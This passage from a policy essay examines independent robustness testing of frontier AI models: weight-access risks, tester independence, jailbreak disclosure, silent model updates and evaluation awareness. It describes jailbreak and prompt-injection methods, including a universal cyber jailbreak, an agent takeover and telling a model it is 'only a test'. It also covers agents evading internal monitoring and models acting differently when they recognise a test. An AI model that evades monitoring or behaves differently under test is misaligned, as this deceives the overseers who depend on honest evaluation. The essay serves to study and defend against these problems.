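The AL and AAL scales are easy to confuse because their names are similar. A tester with AL3 access to one model may still not reach AAL-2 if they have interviewed no staff and seen none of the company's other systems. The scales also put the same tools at different levels. Auditors get the model's raw output scores at AAL-1 and can calculate probabilities from them, but testers get output probabilities only at AL2. The term "grey-box" is also imprecise. Charnock and colleagues use it to include fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues do not in their table of techniques. A robustness standard should therefore list the functions a tester must have instead of relying on a colour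 label or an access level.

### The case against deep access

A developer cannot recall weights once they leak. Anyone with a copy can run the model for years without the developer's filters or monitoring, and without the risk of losing an account. Small testing organisations are unlikely to have the security staff of a large developer, and a spy would need to break into only one organisation that holds a copy. If each of ten testers independently had a 1% chance of leaking its copy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10%.

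In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites this as an example of accidental exposure. The report, written for the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

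Shallower access can leak secrets too. Researchers have used output probabilities to work out details of a model's design, such as the size of its internal layers. A competitor can also train a copycat on many answers from another model. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models.

Knowledge of the defences may be even harder to protect than the weights, because testers remember what they have seen. Someone who has seen the filter scores, the list of unfixed weaknesses and the exact rules for what the filters block knows where to attack. Testers often work for several developers and could accidentally pass on what they have learned. A confidentiality agreement lets the developer sue a tester who leaks a weakness, but cannot make that weakness secret again.

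Deep access also takes up the time of the people who understand the safeguards best. Anthropic kept daily contact with the government testers during critical phases. Charnock and colleagues add that a long test can delay a release, and that the model may change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply. OpenAI has sometimes had outsiders review its methods and evidence when it would have been impractical for them to run the tests. This is cheaper and safer, but the reviewers must rely on the developer's results.

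These are good reasons not to send the weights to every qualified tester, but weaker reasons to refuse access that leaves the weights with the developer.

### Lending a model without handing it over

Hurel and colleagues rate the risks that come with each kind of access. These are some of their ratings:

| Risk | Sending queries | Reading internals | Altering internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
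| Bypassing the safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Tampering with the model | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Using the model to do harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Access that continues after the test | Medium | Not applicable | High |

The ratings are experts' judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They describe how much each kind of access contributes to a threat, not how much giving testers that access would add to the existing threat. For example, sending queries is rated "high" for bypassing safeguards, but any customer can send queries, so refusing them to testers would hardly slow down an attacker. Few outsiders can read a closed model's internals, so giving testers that access does add risk.

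The ratings for altering a model's internals also depend on how the developer sets up access. Tampering is most dangerous if the altered model reaches the public. A developer could host a separate copy for the tester on its own computers and delete it afterwards. The main danger would then be misuse by the tester.

One proposal is for testers to work at the developer's offices, on monitored computers that don't let them take files out. Companies considering a merger use similar "clean rooms" to examine each other's secrets. This setup protects the weights well and would suit a short white-box test of an important model. But it doesn't stop testers from remembering what they saw, and it takes more staff time than any other arrangement, because someone has to prepare the room and supervise the visitors.

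A developer could instead offer a research interface that runs testers' calculations on its own computers and returns only the results. Testers could then use gradients or fine-tuning without holding the weights. A cap on output would make theft slow. If the weights fill a terabyte and the interface returns at most a gigabyte a day, copying them would take nearly three years, by which time the model would be obsolete. Output probabilities could still reveal design details, so the developer would have to round them or limit how many a tester could collect.

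Developers already offer simple versions of this. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API that gave it the final model, a "railfree" version and the full reasoning. METR was measuring the model's performance on software tasks, not its resistance to attack, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. But a robustness tester could use the same access. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already provide AL2 safely. They also wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access to a closed model, so there was less evidence for judging the deeper functions.

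Secure enclaves, the encrypted parts of a computer described earlier, could protect both sides' secrets. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI had tried one on Nvidia's H100 chips, but only with small systems not in commercial use. The later trial with Google's commercial model was still a black-box test, though with better secrecy. Charnock and colleagues say that enclaves need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to run. An enclave also cannot keep a newly found weakness from the tester, since finding weaknesses is the purpose of the test.

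Letting the developer monitor testers can help protect the model from theft, but it can also make the tests less independent. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging testers' sessions and having the developer review their query patterns for signs that someone is trying to copy the model. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the developer cannot observe, so that it cannot train its model to pass. A third organisation could serve both aims by keeping the logs and opening them only if it suspected a theft, though it would then become another target for thieves.

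### Attackers do not have the weights either

A developer might object that this access is irrelevant, because criminals who attack a closed model have only the public service. If a tester breaks the model with gradients that no criminal could compute, the developer seems to lose marks for a danger that does not exist. Most known attacks support the objection. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), lists 34 attacks, and only six require full access to the model.

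The objection holds for a standard that covers only whether today's public service resists a specified attacker for a specified time. A model should not fail that standard because of an attack that requires its gradients.

Attackers can get some of the benefits of white-box access without the weights. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from gradient searches on open-weight models. Many developers also let customers fine-tune models through an API, and Che and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5. If a developer sells fine-tuning, testers need it too, or they will have less access than customers.

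Attackers also outnumber testers and have more time. Deeper access can partly offset this by helping a small team find sooner what attackers would eventually find. Testers should report these results separately from the public service's score, as a warning about future attacks.

The objection fails completely if someone steals the weights. Brundage and colleagues say that at least two leading developers have had AI research secrets stolen, and point out that a thief could run stolen weights without the developer's safeguards. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for tampering, describes cheap methods for removing any safeguards that remain in the weights.

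Even so, the threat of theft is a weak argument for giving robustness testers the weights. In an experiment by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning defeated every unlearning method that left the model useful, so testing closed models for resistance to tampering would probably produce a list of failures. It would be more useful to learn what the model can do without safeguards, by testing a helpful-only version, and how well the developer guards the weights, through a security audit. The harm from a theft also depends on what people can already download. *TamperBench* put the best open-weight models only several months behind the closed ones in early 2026, so a thief's advantage over someone with a free download might not last a year.

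## How independent are testers whom developers admit?

Outsiders can get the deeper access described above only if a developer grants it. In 2026 the leading American developers admitted more testers than before, and some of these testers now work in the companies' offices. But the company being tested usually chooses the testers, decides what they may see, and can often remove material from their reports.

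Honest testers can still produce a misleading result when the developer chooses which of them to admit. In an invented example, ten expert teams try to jailbreak a model. The fastest would need one hour, the next two hours, and so on up to ten. If the developer admitted three teams at random, the first jailbreak would come after 2.75 hours on average. If it admitted the three slowest, the first would come after eight hours.

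### The agreements in late 2026

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has testing agreements with five developers. Its predecessor signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated its earlier partnerships, and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently give it models with reduced or missing safeguards. These models are better suited to testing dangerous abilities than to testing robustness. The announcement mentions AI security but not jailbreaks or prompt injections, though CAISI has tested for both, including in its work with the UK's AISI on Anthropic's filters.

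AISI spends much of its effort on breaking safeguards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes AISI's test of GPT-5.5, in which experts found a universal jailbreak for requests about cyberattacks. They used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to build software that reapplied the jailbreak at every step of a long task. OpenAI supplied the harmful requests. A developer that does this could favour requests its filters handle well, even unintentionally, though in this case the jailbreak worked across the requests.

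Anthropic has gone furthest in letting outsiders into its offices. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, the non-profit evaluator. The six-member team uses Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

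METR's first reports from inside the company show how much those two rules matter. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A tester that Anthropic could silence might not have published that. However, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say only whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. In a companion report on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Readers therefore could not check much of the basis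 for METR's opinion.

Neither report was about jailbreaks. In a separate exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This was adversarial testing, but of internal defences rather than public-facing ones.

Anthropic assigned robustness to a different evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists red-teaming models and testing safeguards among Accenture's tasks. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it may have reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators may not hold its shares, but those other than METR get less access and narrower rights to publish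 than METR does.

OpenAI announced its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16. It admitted Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their work mostly concerns alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended) and safeguards during training and internal use. None of the four is assigned to test whether customers can jailbreak the public product. METR's planned attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring comes closest.

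The terms vary among the four. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo explains that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. If OpenAI controls that work, it would count as first-party testing under the ISO/IEC definition.

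Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who think the programme falls far short of that. Transluce, a non-profit and one of the four evaluators, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It also lists who must approve what, which makes its eventual report easier to judge.

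The table compares the main terms. A dash means that the published accounts give no term.

| Arrangement | Access | Time | Choice of topic | Payment | Right to publish | Developer's right to redact | Jailbreaks or injections in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, five developers | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Continuing | National security | — | — | — | Yes, in practice |
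| UK AISI | Has included unprotected models and filter scores | Varies | Safeguards and dangerous abilities; OpenAI supplied the requests for GPT-5.5 | — | Publishes some results | — | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like | Eleven weeks for the first assessment | Automated AI research | None, but free use of models | Yes, without a veto | Yes; METR may disclose the effect | Not in the first reports |
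| Accenture at Anthropic | Details not settled | Five-year investment | Red-teaming, alignment and safeguards | — | — | — | Yes |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Four months | Agreed scope: whether models subvert control | — | Two reports | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | No |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions and records from one large training run | — | METR sets priorities within the run | — | Yes | Confidential information | Internal monitoring only |
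| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, full reasoning and selected test records | Six weeks | Agreed scope: OpenAI's alignment tests | None; OpenAI pays for computing | Yes, except on internal-only models | Non-public information | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | — | Training runs | — | Will publish some findings | — | No |

The emphasis on alignment makes sense because a model might do serious harm inside the company before anyone releases it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught recent incidents that began earlier in development. These are good arguments for putting evaluators inside companies, but they apply less to jailbreaks, because most attackers target the released product.

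### Rules for admitted testers

Several organisations have proposed rules for this work, and the rules tend to reflect who wrote them. Evaluators themselves wrote AEF-1, the standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, which several testing organisations belong to. SecureBio, a member that tests models for biological risks, helped to write it and has explained how it applies each part:

- **Access.** The tester asks for a version as close as possible to the released product, and for one without safeguards. If the access was too limited, the public report has to admit it.
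- **Money.** SecureBio may charge a company for the cost of a test, but the payment never depends on the result. It discloses any funding.
- **Control.** The tester chooses the methods and writes the conclusions. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information.
- **Redaction.** Developers have no authority to remove results because they are unfavourable. The tester says whether any redactions materially affect the conclusions.

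SecureBio also keeps part of each test hidden from everyone outside the organisation, compares results on the hidden and shared parts, and reports only summary scores so that developers cannot train for particular tasks. Transluce has promised to document its conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, which will let readers see where the pilot falls short of the standard.

Like the anti-malware industry's standard, AEF-1 governs how testers and companies treat each other but doesn't set a minimum strength for the attack. A tester could disclose everything, take no money, and still test a model with weak attacks.

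OpenAI's playbook, written in May 2026 from its experience of having its own models tested, deals with this weakness more directly. It distinguishes tests of what a model can do, tests of how well its safeguards hold, and comparisons between models. For a safeguard test, OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible attack available to the kind of attacker in question, within a defined budget. The report should state which safeguards were running, how the testers attacked, what tools they used and how much effort they could spend. AISI's test of GPT-5.5 illustrates why, since a tester who had only typed prompts by hand might have missed how well the jailbreak worked once software repeated it.

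The playbook also warns that too large a budget can make an attack seem more likely or more serious than it is. This is fair, since every model would fail a test that assumed unlimited money. But a developer could raise the same objection after any bad result, so the tester and developer would need to agree on the budget before the test, just as UL sets the tools and minutes for its tests in advance.

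Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with external safety experts, wrote the principles for outside assessors that the company published in September. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted assessors to examine four areas, including whether its safeguards survive jailbreaks. Assessors would have grey-box access to test this. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. Two months after publishing the principles, OpenAI announced a first phase that largely left jailbreaks out.

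The September principles give assessors more freedom than OpenAI's older contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract extracts that required assessors to get written approval before publishing. The contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models, and anything assessors discovered by using those models, as OpenAI's confidential information. One extract allowed academics to publish results from the public version without approval. A tester who found a jailbreak before launch might therefore have had to find it again in the public version to publish it without approval.

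The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sets out the developers' joint view in a report. The report describes three uses of outside assessors: checking the developer's own tests, testing by independent methods, and supplying skills that the developer lacks. It calls the second use "robustness", meaning the robustness of the evidence, and attacks on safeguards are only part of that use. For tests that attack safeguards, the forum suggests giving testers a model with representative safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and a clear account of what the model should refuse. The list is particularly useful because it saves testers from rediscovering weaknesses the developer already knows about.

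The Frontier Model Forum would otherwise leave most decisions to developers, who would engage assessors when they think it useful and give them only the information necessary. The forum describes this as current practice, not as a standard. It also acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare, and that the field has neither accreditation nor a sustainable way of funding assessors.

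None of these documents settles who should choose the tester. AEF-1 protects testers once they are hired, and OpenAI's playbook improves their tests, but a developer could follow both and still hire only testers it expected to be lenient. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods or standard claims for outsiders to verify, so their verdicts depend on judgement that readers cannot inspect. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI. The problem is less severe for jailbreaks, because a tester can at least count successful attacks and another tester can try to repeat them.

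### Testers who come uninvited

A developer has little influence over a stranger with an ordinary account beyond the power to close it. The image-generation company Midjourney banned Reid Southen, an artist who was testing whether its model reproduced scenes from films, after he reported his first results. It banned his new account after he reported more, according to *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (Marcus and Southen, 2024). Language model developers' terms allow similar bans. Even if developers rarely ban researchers, a careful university may decide not to risk a ban.

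*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend their accounts for the testing. Researchers need both promises because a developer that agreed not to sue could still suspend their accounts. To avoid choosing only friendly researchers, the developer could let a university or another trusted body decide who qualifies, or offer a fair appeal.

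A developer could reasonably worry that criminals would pose as researchers. An outside body could reduce this risk by checking applicants' identities and plans before they start. The safe harbour also would not require the developer to switch off its filters or answer any harmful request. For a test of account monitoring, the outside body could withhold the list of researchers from the developer until the test was over.

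Changing copyright law would help much less. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI safety research from the American ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that researchers were hindered largely by the platforms' control over accounts, which an exemption would not change.

Researchers who find a jailbreak need somewhere to report it. In ordinary software, the coordination centre CERT/CC has handled reports of security flaws since 1988. It tells the affected companies, gives them time to fix the flaws, and then publishes a notice. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a similar system for AI, with a standard report form, reporting programmes that protect researchers, and a shared channel to every affected developer. The shared channel matters because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models.

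In August 2026 few developers offered anything close to this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to disclose jailbreaks without the company's consent, even ones it has already fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers every prompt, output and finding.

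Anthropic's programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks is much more open. Anyone can report a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for reports. Anthropic set it up after the US government reportedly cut off access to the model over its cyber abilities, which suggests that outside pressure can change reporting rules quickly. Anthropic still applies the stricter terms to biological jailbreaks, which are at least as dangerous.

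Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI's successor exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. It prefers users to report bad answers inside the product, but the form there has no place to explain how a jailbreak works. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

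One unanswered email does not show how a company treats reports in general, and both authors have an interest in the matter. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests developers' models, and Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks himself. But their account of the published terms is easy to check. They also accept that some secrecy is necessary, and would let agreements keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set delay.

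Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for the longer term. It would accept reports all year, grade them on one scale, and warn every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. It would later publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long each developer took to fix them. Researchers from several American universities have built an early version of one part, a tool called FLARE-AI that sends reports to CERT/CC. Its success will depend on developers responding.

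The repair times could become a useful part of a robustness standard. The number of reports would be a poor score, because popular models attract more attackers, and if a developer made reporting difficult, its models would seem to have fewer flaws.

### When the audited company chooses and pays

The best experimental evidence on what happens when firms choose and pay their own auditors comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

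They picked 233 of the plants at random and changed the rules for them over two years, while the others kept the old system. The new rules differed in four ways:

- the plants no longer chose their auditors, who instead received plants at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- other technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

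Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, fine solid matter that pollutes the air. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings lay just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant's reading met the standard. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under the two systems, so it was not simply the result of replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

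The plants also polluted less, apparently because accurate audits gave them a reason to. Their pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average relative to the other plants, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

The trial changed four rules at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment, the random assignment or the repeat measurements. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), a study of nearly 17,000 factory audits, found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, and also when the same auditor had visited before. The study was observational, and factories that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways. But its findings are consistent with the trial's, and its result on repeat visits is a reason for caution about evaluators who return to the same developer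 year after year.

### How far the Gujarat result applies to AI

The plants' auditors measured something physical, and a second technician could show that a reading was false. Robustness testers have far more room for honest judgement, because they decide which attacks to try, when to give up and whether an answer is harmful enough to count. A tester who wanted to keep a client could be slightly less persistent without recording a false result, and a repeat test might not expose it. In this respect, the risk may be greater than it was in Gujarat.

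In other respects the problem is smaller. The Gujarat auditors depended on fees from the plants they audited, whereas METR and Transluce take no payment for the work described here. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers every outside assessor payment or free use of its models, regardless of the result, and that some decline. Evaluators who publish under their own names also risk their reputations if someone else easily breaks a model they praised. Nobody has produced evidence that AI evaluators invent results, as the Gujarat auditors apparently did.

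A tester that refuses payment can still depend on the developer in other ways. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR fails the independence tests that apply to accountants. He points to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He adds that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. These facts show that a conflict of interest is possible, but not that METR has softened a finding. METR's later disagreement with Anthropic about the warning threshold is evidence that it has not. Still, readers should not have to rely on METR's willingness to disagree with the company that controls its access.

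Some of the Gujarat remedies would be practical for robustness tests. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their size, and a body outside their control could assign each model to a team from a list of qualified testers. A second team could rerun a sample of the attacks, but it would also need to try new ones, because rerunning attacks can expose false successes but can't show whether the first team searched thoroughly.

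Randomly assigning testers would be risky without the list. The Frontier Model Forum points out that few people combine skill in testing AI with deep knowledge of biology or cyberattacks. If an inexperienced team were assigned the best-defended model and failed to find a jailbreak, that would be very little evidence that the model resists attack, and the developer might have exposed secrets for nothing. With only five or six qualified teams, the same people would also soon be testing the same developers' models again.

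### The case for voluntary access

Developers can point out that testers they admitted voluntarily have found serious flaws, which the developers then fixed quickly. In July 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a prompt injection could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that it fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

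A formal certification system would probably have been slower, judging by how long reviews of cryptographic modules take. CAISI and OpenAI could act quickly partly because they could discuss details openly without first arguing over a public grade. If every finding lowered a published score, developers might share less and dispute more.

Voluntary access can also expose problems that embarrass the company. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how one researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring one major kind of training when the test began. By the time METR published these findings, OpenAI was monitoring all such training for its most capable models.

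These examples strongly support giving testers access before release and letting developers invite the people they find most useful. They are weaker evidence of what happens to most reports. OpenAI chose to describe the one-day repair, and developers have little reason to publicise flaws they took months to fix or decided not to fix. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, but the public cannot tell how many found weaknesses or how many of those weaknesses remain.

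Finding flaws also requires a different relationship with the developer than rating a product does. A tester who helps repair a filter and later grades it is partly grading their own work, and will know its remaining weak points less well than someone who takes a different approach. Developers could keep choosing the testers who help them find and fix flaws, while an outside body assigns a different team to produce any score that buyers or regulators will use.

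## Is the tested model the one the public uses?

An independent team can measure a model's resistance to attack correctly, but the score may not apply to the product people use. The developer may have submitted a special version, or changed the model or its filters since the test. Safeguards may also differ between accounts and platforms. The model may also have detected the test and behaved differently.

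### Special versions

The best-documented cases come from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the Arena let a few developers, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 before it launched Llama 4. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against its rival. The Arena measures popularity, but a developer could improve a robustness score by the same methods.

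Some of this gain is luck. When the researchers entered identical or nearly identical models in the real Arena, the best score still rose. Luck would affect attack success rates in the same way. Suppose a developer submits ten identical copies of a model, each copy faces 300 attacks, and the true success rate is 5%. The copy with the best result would, on average, show a success rate of about 3%.

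When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score that put its Maverick model in second place, but the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. Meta said so in its announcement, though many readers missed it. The version that people could download ranked about 30 places lower when the Arena added it.

A standard could require developers to register one version before the test, and testers to publish the result whatever it was. NIST's face recognition test already works roughly like this. Developers could still run practice tests in private, but a lucky score on one would not carry over to the official test.

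### Changes after the test

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine developers disclose about their hosted models. All nine offered versioned model names, and seven published safety figures. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the published evaluation. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gave results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers could request a version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report did not say which dated version OpenAI had tested. Only Anthropic named the exact version, though some of its figures were the highest from several internal versions.

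A name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases in 19 months. Customers could follow these changes in the release notes, but changes to safeguards are harder to follow because only two of the nine developers marked safety-relevant changes in their notes.

Companies make some changes without announcing them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes among 189 services from ten companies. Researchers sent the services hourly requests for more than four months and tracked the probabilities of the first piece of text in each answer. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might have expected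 to stay the same. This does not show that closed models change less often, because many closed services do not return the probabilities the method needs.

A result can also become more important when a developer gives a model new tools. In April 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* reported that prompt injections on AgentDojo succeeded 11.7% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 0.2% against Claude Opus 4.6. Meta called its tests of Muse Spark as an agent forward-looking because the Meta AI assistant did not yet have the tools that most of the attacks required. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, the next version replaced the tested one in Meta AI and became available to outside developers through an API that supports tool use. Meta evaluated the new version, but if a standard required retests only when the weights changed, a developer could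 add tools to an old model without retesting it.

### Different safeguards for different customers

The same model weights can come with different safeguards depending on which service runs them. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with default content filters that OpenAI's own API does not apply. None of the seven developers with both a chatbot and an API said which dated version the chatbot was using. Hosting companies can also keep a model after its developer withdraws it. Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API.

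Even a developer's own report can mix results from two systems. Meta ran most of its attacks on Muse Spark alone, but it ran several refusal tests on Meta AI, which adds further safeguards. In a test of requests for help with cyberattacks, 9.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 8.2% against Meta AI. That difference is small, but it could be much larger for a developer that relied more on its filters.

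Hosting companies often quantise models, compressing their weights to save money. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed each model's precision. Unofficial resellers are a greater risk, because they may serve a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested several such services and found that one service's "GPT-5" gave answers that differed statistically from those of OpenAI's API.

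### When the model recognises a test

A language model can learn to recognise safety tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark's output mentioned being tested more often than that of any other model it had examined. Meta then used a classifier to search the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, and found them at an average rate of 17.6% on public benchmarks and 1.0% on Meta's unpublished tests. The training data may have included material about the public tests, or Meta's own scenarios may have been more realistic.

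Meta compared the runs in which the model voiced suspicion with the others:

| Test | Suspicious runs | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly declines to answer an unanswerable question | 82% | 57% |
| Makes up details of a missing image | 14% | 32% |
| Score for following the right instructions when they conflict | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Deception score (lower is better) | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The first three differences were statistically significant and the fourth was not, even though the model was suspicious in more than a third of the deception runs. Meta found a significant effect in three of 20 evaluations, but none in its tests of dangerous capabilities. It called the analysis preliminary because something else about a question could have caused both the suspicion and the better answer. A model can also recognise a test without writing that down.

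The effect on harmful requests can be larger. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), a model refused 63.3% of the time when it mentioned being tested and 36.3% when it did not. This gap alone does not prove that recognizing a test increases refusals, because the most obviously harmful requests may cause both suspicion and refusal. But the researchers also inserted sentences about being tested into the model's reasoning, and every such sentence raised refusals above the level for runs without suspicion. Sentences about a test of the model's abilities generally led to more compliance than sentences about a safety test.

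Models do not always look safer when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models on 200 harmful requests with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the introduction said that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance for some models, by 30 percentage points for Qwen2-7B. These were mostly small models responding to explicit statements, so the figures may not apply to a leading model that recognises a test without being told. But if a model complies more readily during tests, an attacker can exploit this by telling it that a conversation is only a test.

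Testers can make a model less likely to recognise a test by writing requests that resemble ordinary use. Nayan and colleagues found that 24 of 37 models could tell test conversations from real ones better than chance. But when the researchers separated the purpose of a prompt from its format, several of the better models did no better than chance, which suggests that they had been recognising the format of a benchmark. Removing mentions of the test from the model's reasoning is less reliable. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) warns that the model may still recognise the test even if it no longer says so.

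### Comparing two sets of answers

Testers who have a reference copy of a model can check whether a service is running the same one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does this by sending the same prompts to the copy and the service many times and comparing the answers.

Suppose a tester asks the reference copy and the service to name a colour, four times each. The reference copy answers red, red, red, blue. The service answers blue, blue, blue, green. The tester then works as follows:

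1. Compare the answers within each set. Three of the six possible pairs match in both sets, which is 50%.
2. Compare the answers between the sets. Three of the 16 possible pairs match, which is about 19%.
3. Calculate the gap: 0.50 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.19, or about 0.63. For two samples from the same model, the gap would be zero on average.
4. Mix the eight answers and divide them into two sets of four in every possible way. Of the 70 ways, ten give a gap at least as large.

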